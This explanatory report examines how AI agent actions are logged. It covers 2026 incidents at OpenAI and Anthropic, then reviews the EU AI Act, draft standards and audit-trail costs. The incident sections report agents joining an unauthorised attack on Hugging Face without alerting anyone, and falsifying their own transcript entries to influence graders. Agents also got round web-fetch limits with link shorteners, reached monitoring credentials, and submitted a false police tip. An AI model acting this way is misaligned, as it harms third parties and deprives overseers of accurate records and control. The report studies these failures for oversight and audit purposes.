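OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation. It also let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation.

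The records showed that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so. OpenAI could therefore learn about the attack from logs, alerts or the victim, but not from the agents.

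The researchers worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available, though it retrieved exact ones for 20 actions as a check.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the rest. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n steps later, the time t₂, the estimate for step k in between is

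t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 and then, 20 steps later, 10:10. The fifth step is given the time 10:02:30. This time is calculated as if every step took equally long, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

To test the estimates, the researchers hid known times and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weaker evidence of the estimates' accuracy over long stretches without any. The estimates are good enough to show which day an agent joined the attack, but they may not show which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart. EU trading rules address this problem by requiring events to be numbered in sequence.

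The researchers also used the message board to measure how complete the transcripts were. Every message on the board should correspond to an action in some agent's transcript, just as every decision a client received in Shaw's tests should have had a record in the chain. The researchers picked 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93. For six more they could identify the likely agent but not the action, and for one they could not identify the agent.

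From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% by the usual statistical formula. The figure also covers only agents that used the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so an agent that took part without ever using it could be missing.

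Much of the missing activity disappeared in one of two ways:

- **Container resets.** A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. By a separate estimate, resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board.
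- **Transcripts cut short.** Some messages in the sample dated from after the end of their author's transcript, in one case by about three and a half hours.

The researchers also couldn't say why many of the agents stopped. A large number of runs ended at around the same time early on 12 July, including all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The researchers didn't examine how those transcripts ended, so OpenAI's records may well show the cause. A closing entry in each transcript giving the reason it ended would have let the researchers find the cause without a separate investigation.

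OpenAI's selection of transcripts made more difference than these gaps. The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they and OpenAI traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers had asked for a broader set in early August, weeks after the incident, and OpenAI had replied that assembling all of it would take substantial extra time. They received a nearly complete set on 15 August, and only then discovered how extensively the agents had tampered with their own transcripts.

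Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed. The broad findings are fairly reliable because many transcripts and messages support them. Claims that an agent never did something are weaker because they depend on the model having recognised every case.

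### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they saw were small tests, and none hid a larger operation, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes. They found no case of an agent successfully removing an earlier entry.

OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both reports came out on 26 August, and neither explains the difference. Graders and monitors may read different records from the ones OpenAI gave the researchers, or OpenAI may not have counted the same cases. Knowing which copy was reliable would be important to an investigator.

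The agents had a reason to tamper with their transcripts, because they believed that a scorer would read them to check for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. The researchers found little sign that the agents wanted to mislead people. But an agent has a reason to change any record that affects its score, and firms increasingly use transcripts both to grade agents and to supervise them.

Agents could edit log files inside their containers, and often did, but those edits didn't affect the transcripts that the researchers read, because separate software produced them. A log therefore has to come from software that the agent can't change and that observes the action directly, instead of relying on a report from inside the agent's environment. A hash chain doesn't remove this need, because an entry that was false when written will still pass verification.

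Moving a log to another machine doesn't protect it if the agent can get an administrator's password for that machine. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By that day, agents also had administrator rights on the package server, but OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the board before then, but they can't rule it out. Copying the messages elsewhere as they arrived would have removed this doubt.

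### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own tests two days later. It searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

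The transcripts contained enough information to reveal three intrusions within about two days of the review starting, but no one had examined them for up to three months. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found others from runs that turned out to have had internet access. These revealed a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January, and involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had tried to abort its task.

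A transcript field stating whether the agent had internet access would have to be based on network data, such as a list of the outside addresses that the agent's machine contacted. If the software had filled in the field from the test's settings, the field could have been wrong in these cases, because a misconfiguration had given internet access to tests that were supposed to be offline.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. They included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

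Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before the search began. Planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the search misses.

Keeping the transcripts also let Anthropic correct its interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement after rereading the transcripts and rerunning the models from points within them. It now thinks it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

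METR will also investigate these incidents, with broader access than it had at OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should make it easier to check whether anything similar happened earlier.

### A false police tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was the police department's site for information about unsolved killings.

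The Philadelphia police and Anthropic both had a record of the fake murder tip, but neither knew about it at first. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered police records but the e-mail announcing it went to a spam folder. It also reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was made. The police made the case public on 9 October and criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time.

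This action would have been hard to find by searching for errors or refusals, because the form accepted the tip and nothing blocked it. The harness may have recorded it like any other completed task. Anthropic had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, but that search was for break-ins and wouldn't necessarily have picked up a form filled in on a public website. A search for this kind of mistake would have to look for calls that send information to real people or organisations during a test.

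On the day the police announced the case, Anthropic published its own account, without naming the organisations involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour it found into four groups:

- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
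- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic considers all of this much less serious than the break-ins and reports minimal real-world impact.

The last two groups are workarounds, and they may include modified retries. If a log contains only successful requests, a shortened link looks like an ordinary page visit, because the log omits any earlier refusal that would make the visit suspicious. Reviewers could search for this pattern by listing every refused address and checking whether the same agent later reached the same page another way.

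### Failures to record, to search and to act

A firm can fail to make a record, fail to find a record it has, or find the record and not respond to it. Each failure has a different remedy, so it helps to distinguish them.

| Kind of failure | Case | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Resets and transcripts cut short at OpenAI | Up to a tenth of the activity on the board |
| Recording | No times for individual actions | Estimates that can be hours off |
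| Recording | Falsified entries | Doubt about what some agents did |
| Searching | Anthropic's incidents from April onwards | Up to three months |
| Searching | Anthropic's January incident | About seven months |
| Searching | The false police tip | 72 days |
| Acting | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Two weeks in which to prevent the intrusion |
| Acting | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Five and a half hours |

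Fuller logs alone would not have shortened any of the delays in the lower half of the table, because Anthropic already had the transcripts and OpenAI's staff already had the alert. Citigroup's staff also had hundreds of alerts that they did not escalate. These cases are a fair objection to treating better records as the main answer to such incidents.

But the comparison is biased. A failure to search is discovered once someone searches, but an action that left no record may never be discovered, so the known cases probably understate how often recording fails. OpenAI's missing activity could be measured only because the agents had left messages on a board that survived the resets.

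How a firm records actions also affects how well it can search them. OpenAI's search for various signs of intrusion found about 30% of the relevant activity, while a search for the board's name found about 90%. The second search was simple because every agent that used the board had that name in its transcript. Consistent labels for refusals, outside addresses and linked attempts would make other searches just as simple, and investigators would not need to know in advance what an incident looked like.

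Even a rough count of the package server's entries might have been enough to reveal the misuse at OpenAI. The part of the server that hosted the agents' message board held about 18.8 million entries besides the messages themselves. On a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of these looked like ordinary use. Most seemed to come from agents trying to reach web addresses connected with the tests, or using the server to pass data to and from places they weren't supposed to reach.

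## What laws and technical standards ask agent logs to contain

The EU AI Act, the main law on AI logs, does not mention blocked, abandoned or retried actions, and its logging rules do not apply until December 2027. The clearest requirement to record blocked actions is in a non-binding draft that one person submitted to an internet standards body.

### Who has to keep logs under the AI Act

The AI Act is binding throughout the EU, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or performs safety functions in some regulated products. The shop's refund agent and most programming agents would probably fall outside this group.

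Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- monitoring by the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system

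Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, as Article 26 does for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control, and other laws can change the period. As Shaw notes, a 2026 amendment postponed these obligations. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Whether "events" includes actions that never took effect

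The Act does not define "event". Suppose a recruitment agent tries to send rejection e-mails to 300 applicants, and a policy check blocks it because no recruiter has reviewed the list. The agent then sends the same e-mails in 30 batches of ten, which the check allows.

A narrow reading of Article 12 would not require a record of the blocked call, because nobody received an e-mail and the system's effect on the world did not change. The only part of the article that lists specific contents gives this reading some support. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it requires a record of the input data that led to a match, but not of the input data for searches that found nothing. However, that list is a minimum for one kind of system, and there is an obvious privacy reason not to store the face of everyone who walked past a camera.

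On a broad reading, the refusal is an event, because the agent made a request and the check decided on it. Article 12 also refers to situations that "may result" in a risk. An agent trying to reject 300 people without review is such a situation, even if its first attempt fails. If the log omits the refusal, it shows only 30 permitted calls.

The broad reading is stronger for blocked actions than for a draft that the agent drops in its reasoning, because in that case nothing has happened outside the model and the provider of the recruitment system may never receive the text. When the agent retries, each of the 30 calls is an event on either reading, but Article 12 does not require the log to connect them to the refused call. No court has settled these questions, since the duty does not yet apply.

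A provider could also accept the broad reading and still log little, because Article 12 concerns what the system can record. A product arguably meets this requirement if it can log the arguments of refused calls but omits them by default. Articles 19 and 26 then require keeping only the logs that the system actually generated.

### The reported investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by agents they were testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

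These investigations would be unlikely to clarify Article 12, because they would fall under the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models. Those rules require providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission, but not to log every event. They also let the Commission demand information. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI for its record of the connection that its network controls denied on 9 July, but Article 12 did not oblige OpenAI to make one.

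The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes a little further. Companies that sign it agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, along with any related patterns they have detected, such as data on near misses. A blocked attempt to leave a sandbox would probably count as a near miss. But the commitment applies only after a serious incident, and a company can't report a pattern if it didn't keep the records needed to detect it.

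### The European draft standard on logging

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves out. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart are preparing one on logging, *prEN 18229-1*. Following it will be voluntary, but if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems built to it meet the legal requirements it covers.

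CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and the text can still change. CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that this includes an expected change "which does not occur". A blocked action fits this wording well. When the recruitment agent asks to send 300 e-mails, the expected change is that they go out, and the block prevents it. An abandoned action fits only if something had created the expectation, such as an approval that the agent never used. The wording is hard to apply to a sentence in a reasoning trace.

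Another note is less helpful for retries because it allows one event to consist of several occurrences or a set of related ones. A provider could therefore plausibly log 50 refused attempts as a single event. Given the earlier calculation for repeated attempts, the log would then need to include at least the number of attempts, and preferably what the agent changed between them.

The provider chooses which events to log, based on an assessment of how the system could cause harm, so an event can fit the definition without having to be logged. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, the draft covers the risk management activities for identifying the events to log. CEN also requires the provider to keep reassessing the choice. This flexibility is useful to firms, but two providers of similar agents could disagree about whether a refusal matters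 enough to log.

The draft's definition of harm affects that choice. It covers injury to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. An agent that overpaid a customer by $225 would cost the shop money, but probably wouldn't cause harm in this sense. The refusal before the overpayment might still belong in the log under the heading for events that help the deployer monitor the system.

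Most of the draft's example events come from other kinds of AI. They include changes in sensor readings, processor use, prediction accuracy and data quality. A change in "security status" is perhaps the closest example to a refused tool call. None of the headings for events to log mentions tool calls, approvals or refusals.

Two other provisions could help investigators more. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a provider couldn't rely on a hash chain alone.

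### The international standard on logging

CEN's draft relies for part of its content on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, wrote the text. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, but stresses that neither this standard nor CEN's was finished.

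The published scope of ISO/IEC's standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. It does not single out agents or blocked, abandoned or repeated actions. CEN's catalogue gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. A firm designing its logs before then has to work from drafts.

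### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, address agents much more directly. These proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Their appearance on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF endorses them.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which specifies a format for log entries, covers blocked actions in the most detail. The first version, from March 2026, already included the outcome "denied", but it did not specify when the software had to write the entry. A firm could therefore comply with that version by writing the entire log after the fact, and such a log would be weak evidence that a check had stopped anything.

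The August revision closed part of this gap. Each entry states whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The software has to record a decision to deny an action or refer it to a person before the action could run. For systems that are high-risk under the AI Act's list of uses, it also has to write an entry before an agent changes anything in an outside system, moves money or delegates work to another agent. Each such action should then have two entries, one for the authorisation and one for the result. Shaw's measurements show that writing entries before actions run is feasible at moderate volumes.

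The draft has changed quickly since then. Shaw cites revision 11, from November 2026, which still requires a prior record of denied and high-risk actions and adds signed statements that a log is complete. The signer is answerable for that claim, but it could still be false. Shaw also quotes another individual draft, which describes completeness as a question that "no check of records can answer".

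A record of a denial could meet the August revision's minimum requirements and contain very little information. The table compares the draft with what an investigator would want to know about the shop's blocked $450 refund.

| What an investigator would want | August revision of the draft |
|---|---|
| Time and identifier | Required |
| Tool and arguments | Not required for a denied decision; for a tool call, the tool's name and a hash of the arguments |
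| Rule that blocked the action | Optional |
| Policy version | No separate field |
| Reason for the denial | Optional, though recommended where an outside authority has verified the agent's identity |
| Person who intervened | Optional, preferably under a pseudonym |
| Message the agent received | No field |
| Earlier attempt at the same goal | No field |

An entry could therefore meet the requirements by recording only that the check made a decision of the type "reject" at 14:02:07 and that the outcome was "denied", without showing what was refused. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log for privacy reasons and suggests keeping any that a firm needs in a separate system, linked by the entry's identifier. An investigator could then read the $450 only if the shop had set up that system.

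The word "success" could also mislead a reader. In an entry written after an action, it means that the action finished as intended, but in an entry written beforehand, it means only that the check allowed the action. Suppose the payment company never answers the shop's second request for $225. The entry written before the request would still read "success", and a reader would have to check the timing field to know that the money might not have moved.

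The timing rule also has a loophole, because it applies only to entries classed as decisions or as delegations to another agent. If the software records a refusal as a tool call with the outcome "denied", then under the draft the software may write the entry at any time.

Abandoned actions are barely covered. The software can record how many alternatives the agent considered, but not what they were, and "abandoned" is not one of the listed outcomes. Each session should end with a closing entry, which would help to show whether the agent gave up or ran out of time. The entry can give a cause, such as a policy or a manual stop, but does not have to.

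Each entry points to the one before it in the session, which shows where a retry falls in the order of events but not its purpose. The draft has codes for requests that look like copies of earlier ones, because an attacker may resend a captured request. An agent that resends a refund request because the reply was lost could trigger the same code, and the log would then wrongly show a suspected attack.

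The August revision also lets an agent write its own log if no outside authority has verified the agent's identity, although Sharif acknowledges that such a log is weaker evidence. The falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts confirm this weakness.

Firms should also be careful with the draft's guide to complying with other rules, which contains errors. The August revision attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, although the postponement had already become law. It also says the ISO/IEC standard is about life-cycle processes and the CEN draft is about transparency, when both are about logging.

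### Other drafts at the IETF

Several other individual drafts also propose that logs record the decision about an action. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) gives the clearest reason. Unlike a log of actions, a log of decisions shows when an agent had permission to do something but never did it, as well as any denials and expired requests.

This is useful for one kind of abandoned action. Suppose a manager approves a $450 refund and the agent then drops it, leaving the customer waiting. The unused approval is the only sign that the shop meant to pay. It wouldn't show whether the agent decided against the refund or the harness crashed, so the log would still need a closing entry.

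*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a format that records a decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the request goes out. The format ties the decision cryptographically to the exact request, which would help expose swaps like the one Arslan found in Janus. Sahu (2026) proposes receipts that would put the attempted action, the policy decision and the outcome in one signed record.

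Retries get less attention than denials. One draft proposal would give the policy check a count of how many times it has already refused an action, and would let an agent label a call as a continuation of an earlier attempt. The count would be valuable in a log, but the label is less reliable because it relies on the agent's own report.

The drafts also differ on what should happen when a check or its log fails. Shaw describes one that requires the system to durably store the use of an approval before it allows the action. Under another, software that only observes an agent should generally let the action proceed despite the failure. The two are compatible as long as nobody mistakes an observer's log for a record of enforcement.

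A standard is not close to being agreed. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session on the subject in May 2026, and the IETF declined the request on 6 July. By November, Shaw described the effort as having such a session but not yet a working group, the committee that would normally develop an IETF standard. According to a related architecture draft on the IETF's site, auditors need to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Those links would cover much of what the refund example requires if they also connected each attempt to the next.

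### Conventions for monitoring software

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose conventions let monitoring tools from different companies read each other's data. The conventions are voluntary, but they may influence more agent logs than any of the drafts, because developers often adopt whatever their monitoring software supports.

Its conventions for generative AI describe a timed record for each run of an agent and each tool it executes. The record includes the tool's name and the call's identifier, and a firm can add the arguments and the result. The project still marked the versions published in 2025 as under development, and they had no dedicated field for a refusal by a policy check. A record of a tool's execution is also of limited use for blocked actions, because a refused tool never executes.

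The project's older conventions for web requests handle repeats better, because they include a count of how many times the software has resent a request. If the shop's harness automatically resent its unanswered refund request, the count would show it. The count would not connect the refused $450 refund to the two requests for $225, because those are new requests.

### NIST and FINRA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly asked questions about agent logs. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for consultation, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which imposes no duties. The paper asks how agents could log their actions and intentions in a way that others can verify, and how to trace an action back to the person who authorised it.

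An older NIST catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, matters more in practice because US federal agencies must apply it to their computer systems, including any agents that run on them. Each agency chooses which types of event to log, and each entry must include the event's outcome. The catalogue's examples of events to log include failed attempts to gain access, so it clearly covers some unsuccessful actions, but it doesn't require an entry for every refused tool call.

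The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warns in its December 2025 annual oversight report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to limit what agents can do, and where a person should supervise them. The report creates no new requirements, and it doesn't specify whether "actions and decisions" includes those that a control stopped.

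Existing rules still apply when a broker uses an agent. If the agent sends an order to an exchange, the firm must report it just as it would a human trader's order. If the firm's own control blocks the order first, the duty to report it is as uncertain as it would be for a human trader's order, and FINRA's report does not resolve this.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to asking for records of abandoned plans. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability, and asks for rejected plans to be logged.

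A "rejected plan" could be one that a policy check or a person refused, or one that the agent considered and dropped. Requiring logs of the second kind would go beyond every other text here, and most firms couldn't comply without access to their agent's raw reasoning. A workable requirement would cover plans that the agent had submitted to someone, such as a list of steps it showed a user for approval.

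The Consensus has no legal force, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not a policy document. They acknowledge that practice on these principles is much more mature in some cases than in others.

### How the rules compare

The table compares these texts with the trading rules. "Not named" means the text or its published scope does not explicitly mention that kind of action, though a general term such as "event" might still include it.

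| Text | Force | Blocked actions | Abandoned actions | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Binding on exchanges and brokers | Yes, if another firm or an exchange rejects the order; unclear if the firm's own control does | Yes, for cancelled orders | Recorded as new orders |
| EU Regulation 2017/580 | Binding on trading venues | Yes, for orders the venue rejects | Yes, for cancelled orders | Recorded as new orders |
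| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Binding on high-frequency traders | Yes for rejections; unclear for in-house blocks | Yes, for cancelled orders | Recorded as new orders |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Binding on high-risk AI from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named; probably included where relevant to risk | Not named | Not named |
| CEN's logging standard | Draft; voluntary | Not named, but fits the definition of an event | Not named; fits only if someone expected the action | Not named; one event may cover several attempts |
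| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026; voluntary | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Agent Audit Trail, August revision | Individual draft | Yes, and before the action could run | Only an optional count of alternatives | No link between attempts |
| OpenTelemetry, 2025 versions | Voluntary | Not named | Not named | A count of resent web requests |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies | Failed access is an example; the agency chooses | Not named | Not named |
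| FINRA's oversight report | Guidance for brokers | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Singapore Consensus | Recommendation | Yes, as rejected plans | Perhaps, as rejected plans | Not named |

As the last column shows, none of these texts clearly requires a log to link a refused action to the changed version that followed, which is the gap that matters most for the refund example. The trading rules require a history of each order, but a trader who splits a rejected order in two creates two new orders, each with its own history. Tool calls vary more than orders do, so a missing link between two calls is harder to reconstruct.

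Requirements to record blocks inside the operator's own systems are the next weakest. The operator may hold the only useful record of these blocks, but the text that most clearly requires one is an individual draft. The AI Act probably covers some of them, but only in high-risk systems.

The lack of a rule on abandoned actions is defensible for private drafts, which firms often can't obtain, but harder to defend once an agent has begun to act. EU venues use separate codes for cancellations by the firm and by the venue. The AI texts require no equivalent, so a log could comply with any of them and still not show whether the agent stopped halfway by choice or because something stopped it.

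## What full records cost in money and privacy

The United States is cutting back the Consolidated Audit Trail, one of the most complete records of orders that never trade. Its initial 2025 budget was about $249 million, more than four times the $55.8 million a year that the SEC estimated in 2016. The SEC's choice of what to cut is useful evidence for deciding how much an agent's log should keep.

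### Why the audit trail became expensive

Trading grew much faster than the planners expected. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC's order of 27 March 2026, in the Federal Register (2026), gives a projection of 820 to 830 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) of stored data for 2025, about 28 times the first estimate. Quotes from options market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, account for about 44% of the volume.

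Meanwhile, the cost of each record fell. CAT LLC, the company that runs the system for the exchanges, paid $136 million in cloud fees for 109 trillion events in 2022, or $1.25 per million events. In 2024 it paid $135 million for 154 trillion events, or 88 cents per million. Several rounds of savings brought the 2025 budget down to about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

### What the SEC cut and what it kept

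The SEC made the main cuts in three steps. *Declawing the CAT* (National Law Review, 2025) describes the first, and the SEC's orders describe the other two.

| Date | What the SEC cut | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Daily early linking of each order's events; most rebuilding of late data; storage beyond five years | Final linking five days after the trade; early linking on request |
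| January 2026 | Customers' names, addresses and birth years, including those already stored | An anonymous code for each customer |
| March 2026 | Data older than three years; market makers' options quotes older than six months; exchanges' reports of orders they reject | Changes, cancellations and trades; final linking, a day later than before |

The September relief mostly postponed work. CAT LLC estimated that dropping the daily early linking would save $2–3 million a year, while each early run that a regulator requests would cost $8,000–12,000. Linking can wait because every event arrives with identifiers that software can match later. An agent's operator could also wait for an investigation before building a searchable index, but the harness would still have to record which earlier call a retry follows when the retry happens.

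The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) removed the personal details. The SEC reasoned that criminals had become better at breaking into systems and that regulators could get a customer's name fairly efficiently by asking the broker. PLANSPONSOR reported in April that advanced AI models had since added to the security worries. The anonymous code stayed because it lets regulators follow one customer's orders across several brokers.

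Removing customers' details from the audit trail gives some protection, because the trail held the details of many brokers' customers in one place, while each broker holds only those of its own customers. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, points out that hackers could still steal the same details from banks and brokers. It argues that the removal therefore slows regulators down without protecting anyone.

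The three-year limit is harder to defend. The time limit for bringing a federal securities fraud case is generally five years, and the SEC accepts that investigators sometimes need older data. In one search tool, only 2% of requests in most of 2025 concerned trades more than three years old, but a fraud case could depend on one of those requests. CAT LLC estimated that deleting the older data would save $8.8–12 million a year, only about $2 million more than the $7.2–9.8 million saved by moving it to slower, cheaper storage.

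The cut to exchanges' reports of rejected orders is the closest parallel to leaving an agent's blocked actions out of its logs. CAT LLC told the SEC that, as far as it understood, the exchanges had never used these reports for regulation. That is evidence against recording every refusal, but it has weaknesses. The exchanges had long disputed the duty to report rejections, and in 2020 an exemption let them report only some, so regulators may never have had a complete set to use. The cut saves about $500,000 a year, less than 1% of the savings expected from the March package. The firm that sent a rejected order must also still report sending it, but when an agent's operator blocks a call in-house, nobody else reports it.

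The SEC kept changes and cancellations in the audit trail, and investigators use them. Better Markets cites the case of Zachary Stevenson, whom the SEC charged in 2024 with making more than $380,000 by placing orders to move prices and then cancelling them. SEC staff used the audit trail to uncover the scheme. The SEC's older broker records would have left out the cancelled orders.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, which created the audit trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run the system with money from Congress, and that firms would still report substantially the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Better Markets wants the SEC to secure the money before taking over the system,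 according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

### A storage estimate for agents

Little evidence has been published on what agent logs cost to run. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems and classed only three as audits and two as studies of operations. The cost therefore has to be estimated with a rough calculation.

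Suppose a firm's agents run 10,000 sessions a day with 50 tool calls each. Every call produces a decision record and an outcome record of 2 kilobytes each, and every session leaves a transcript of 1 megabyte. The entries then take up 2 gigabytes a day and the transcripts 10. The yearly cost, once the store has filled up, is

cost = 12 GB × days kept × price per GB per year

The audit trail's final 2025 budget included about $122 million for cloud hosting, or roughly 15 cents per gigabyte stored. A smaller firm would get smaller discounts and would also need backups and an index, so the table uses $1 per gigabyte.

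| Records kept for | Data stored | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 360 GB | $360 |
| Six months | About 2,200 GB | $2,200 |
| Five years | About 21,900 GB | $21,900 |

If one call in ten is blocked, fails or repeats an earlier one, leaving those calls out of the five-year log would save about $365 a year. The transcripts affect the cost much more. If they averaged 10 megabytes, as they might for long programming sessions, the five-year cost would rise to about $186,000.

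Storage is therefore a poor reason to omit refusals. The staff time needed to review them is a better reason, since Citigroup's staff could not keep up with the alerts they already had. A firm can reduce both costs by keeping full content only for high-risk tools, such as those that issue refunds, send e-mail or delete files. For other tools, the log would keep only the time, the tool's name and the decision.

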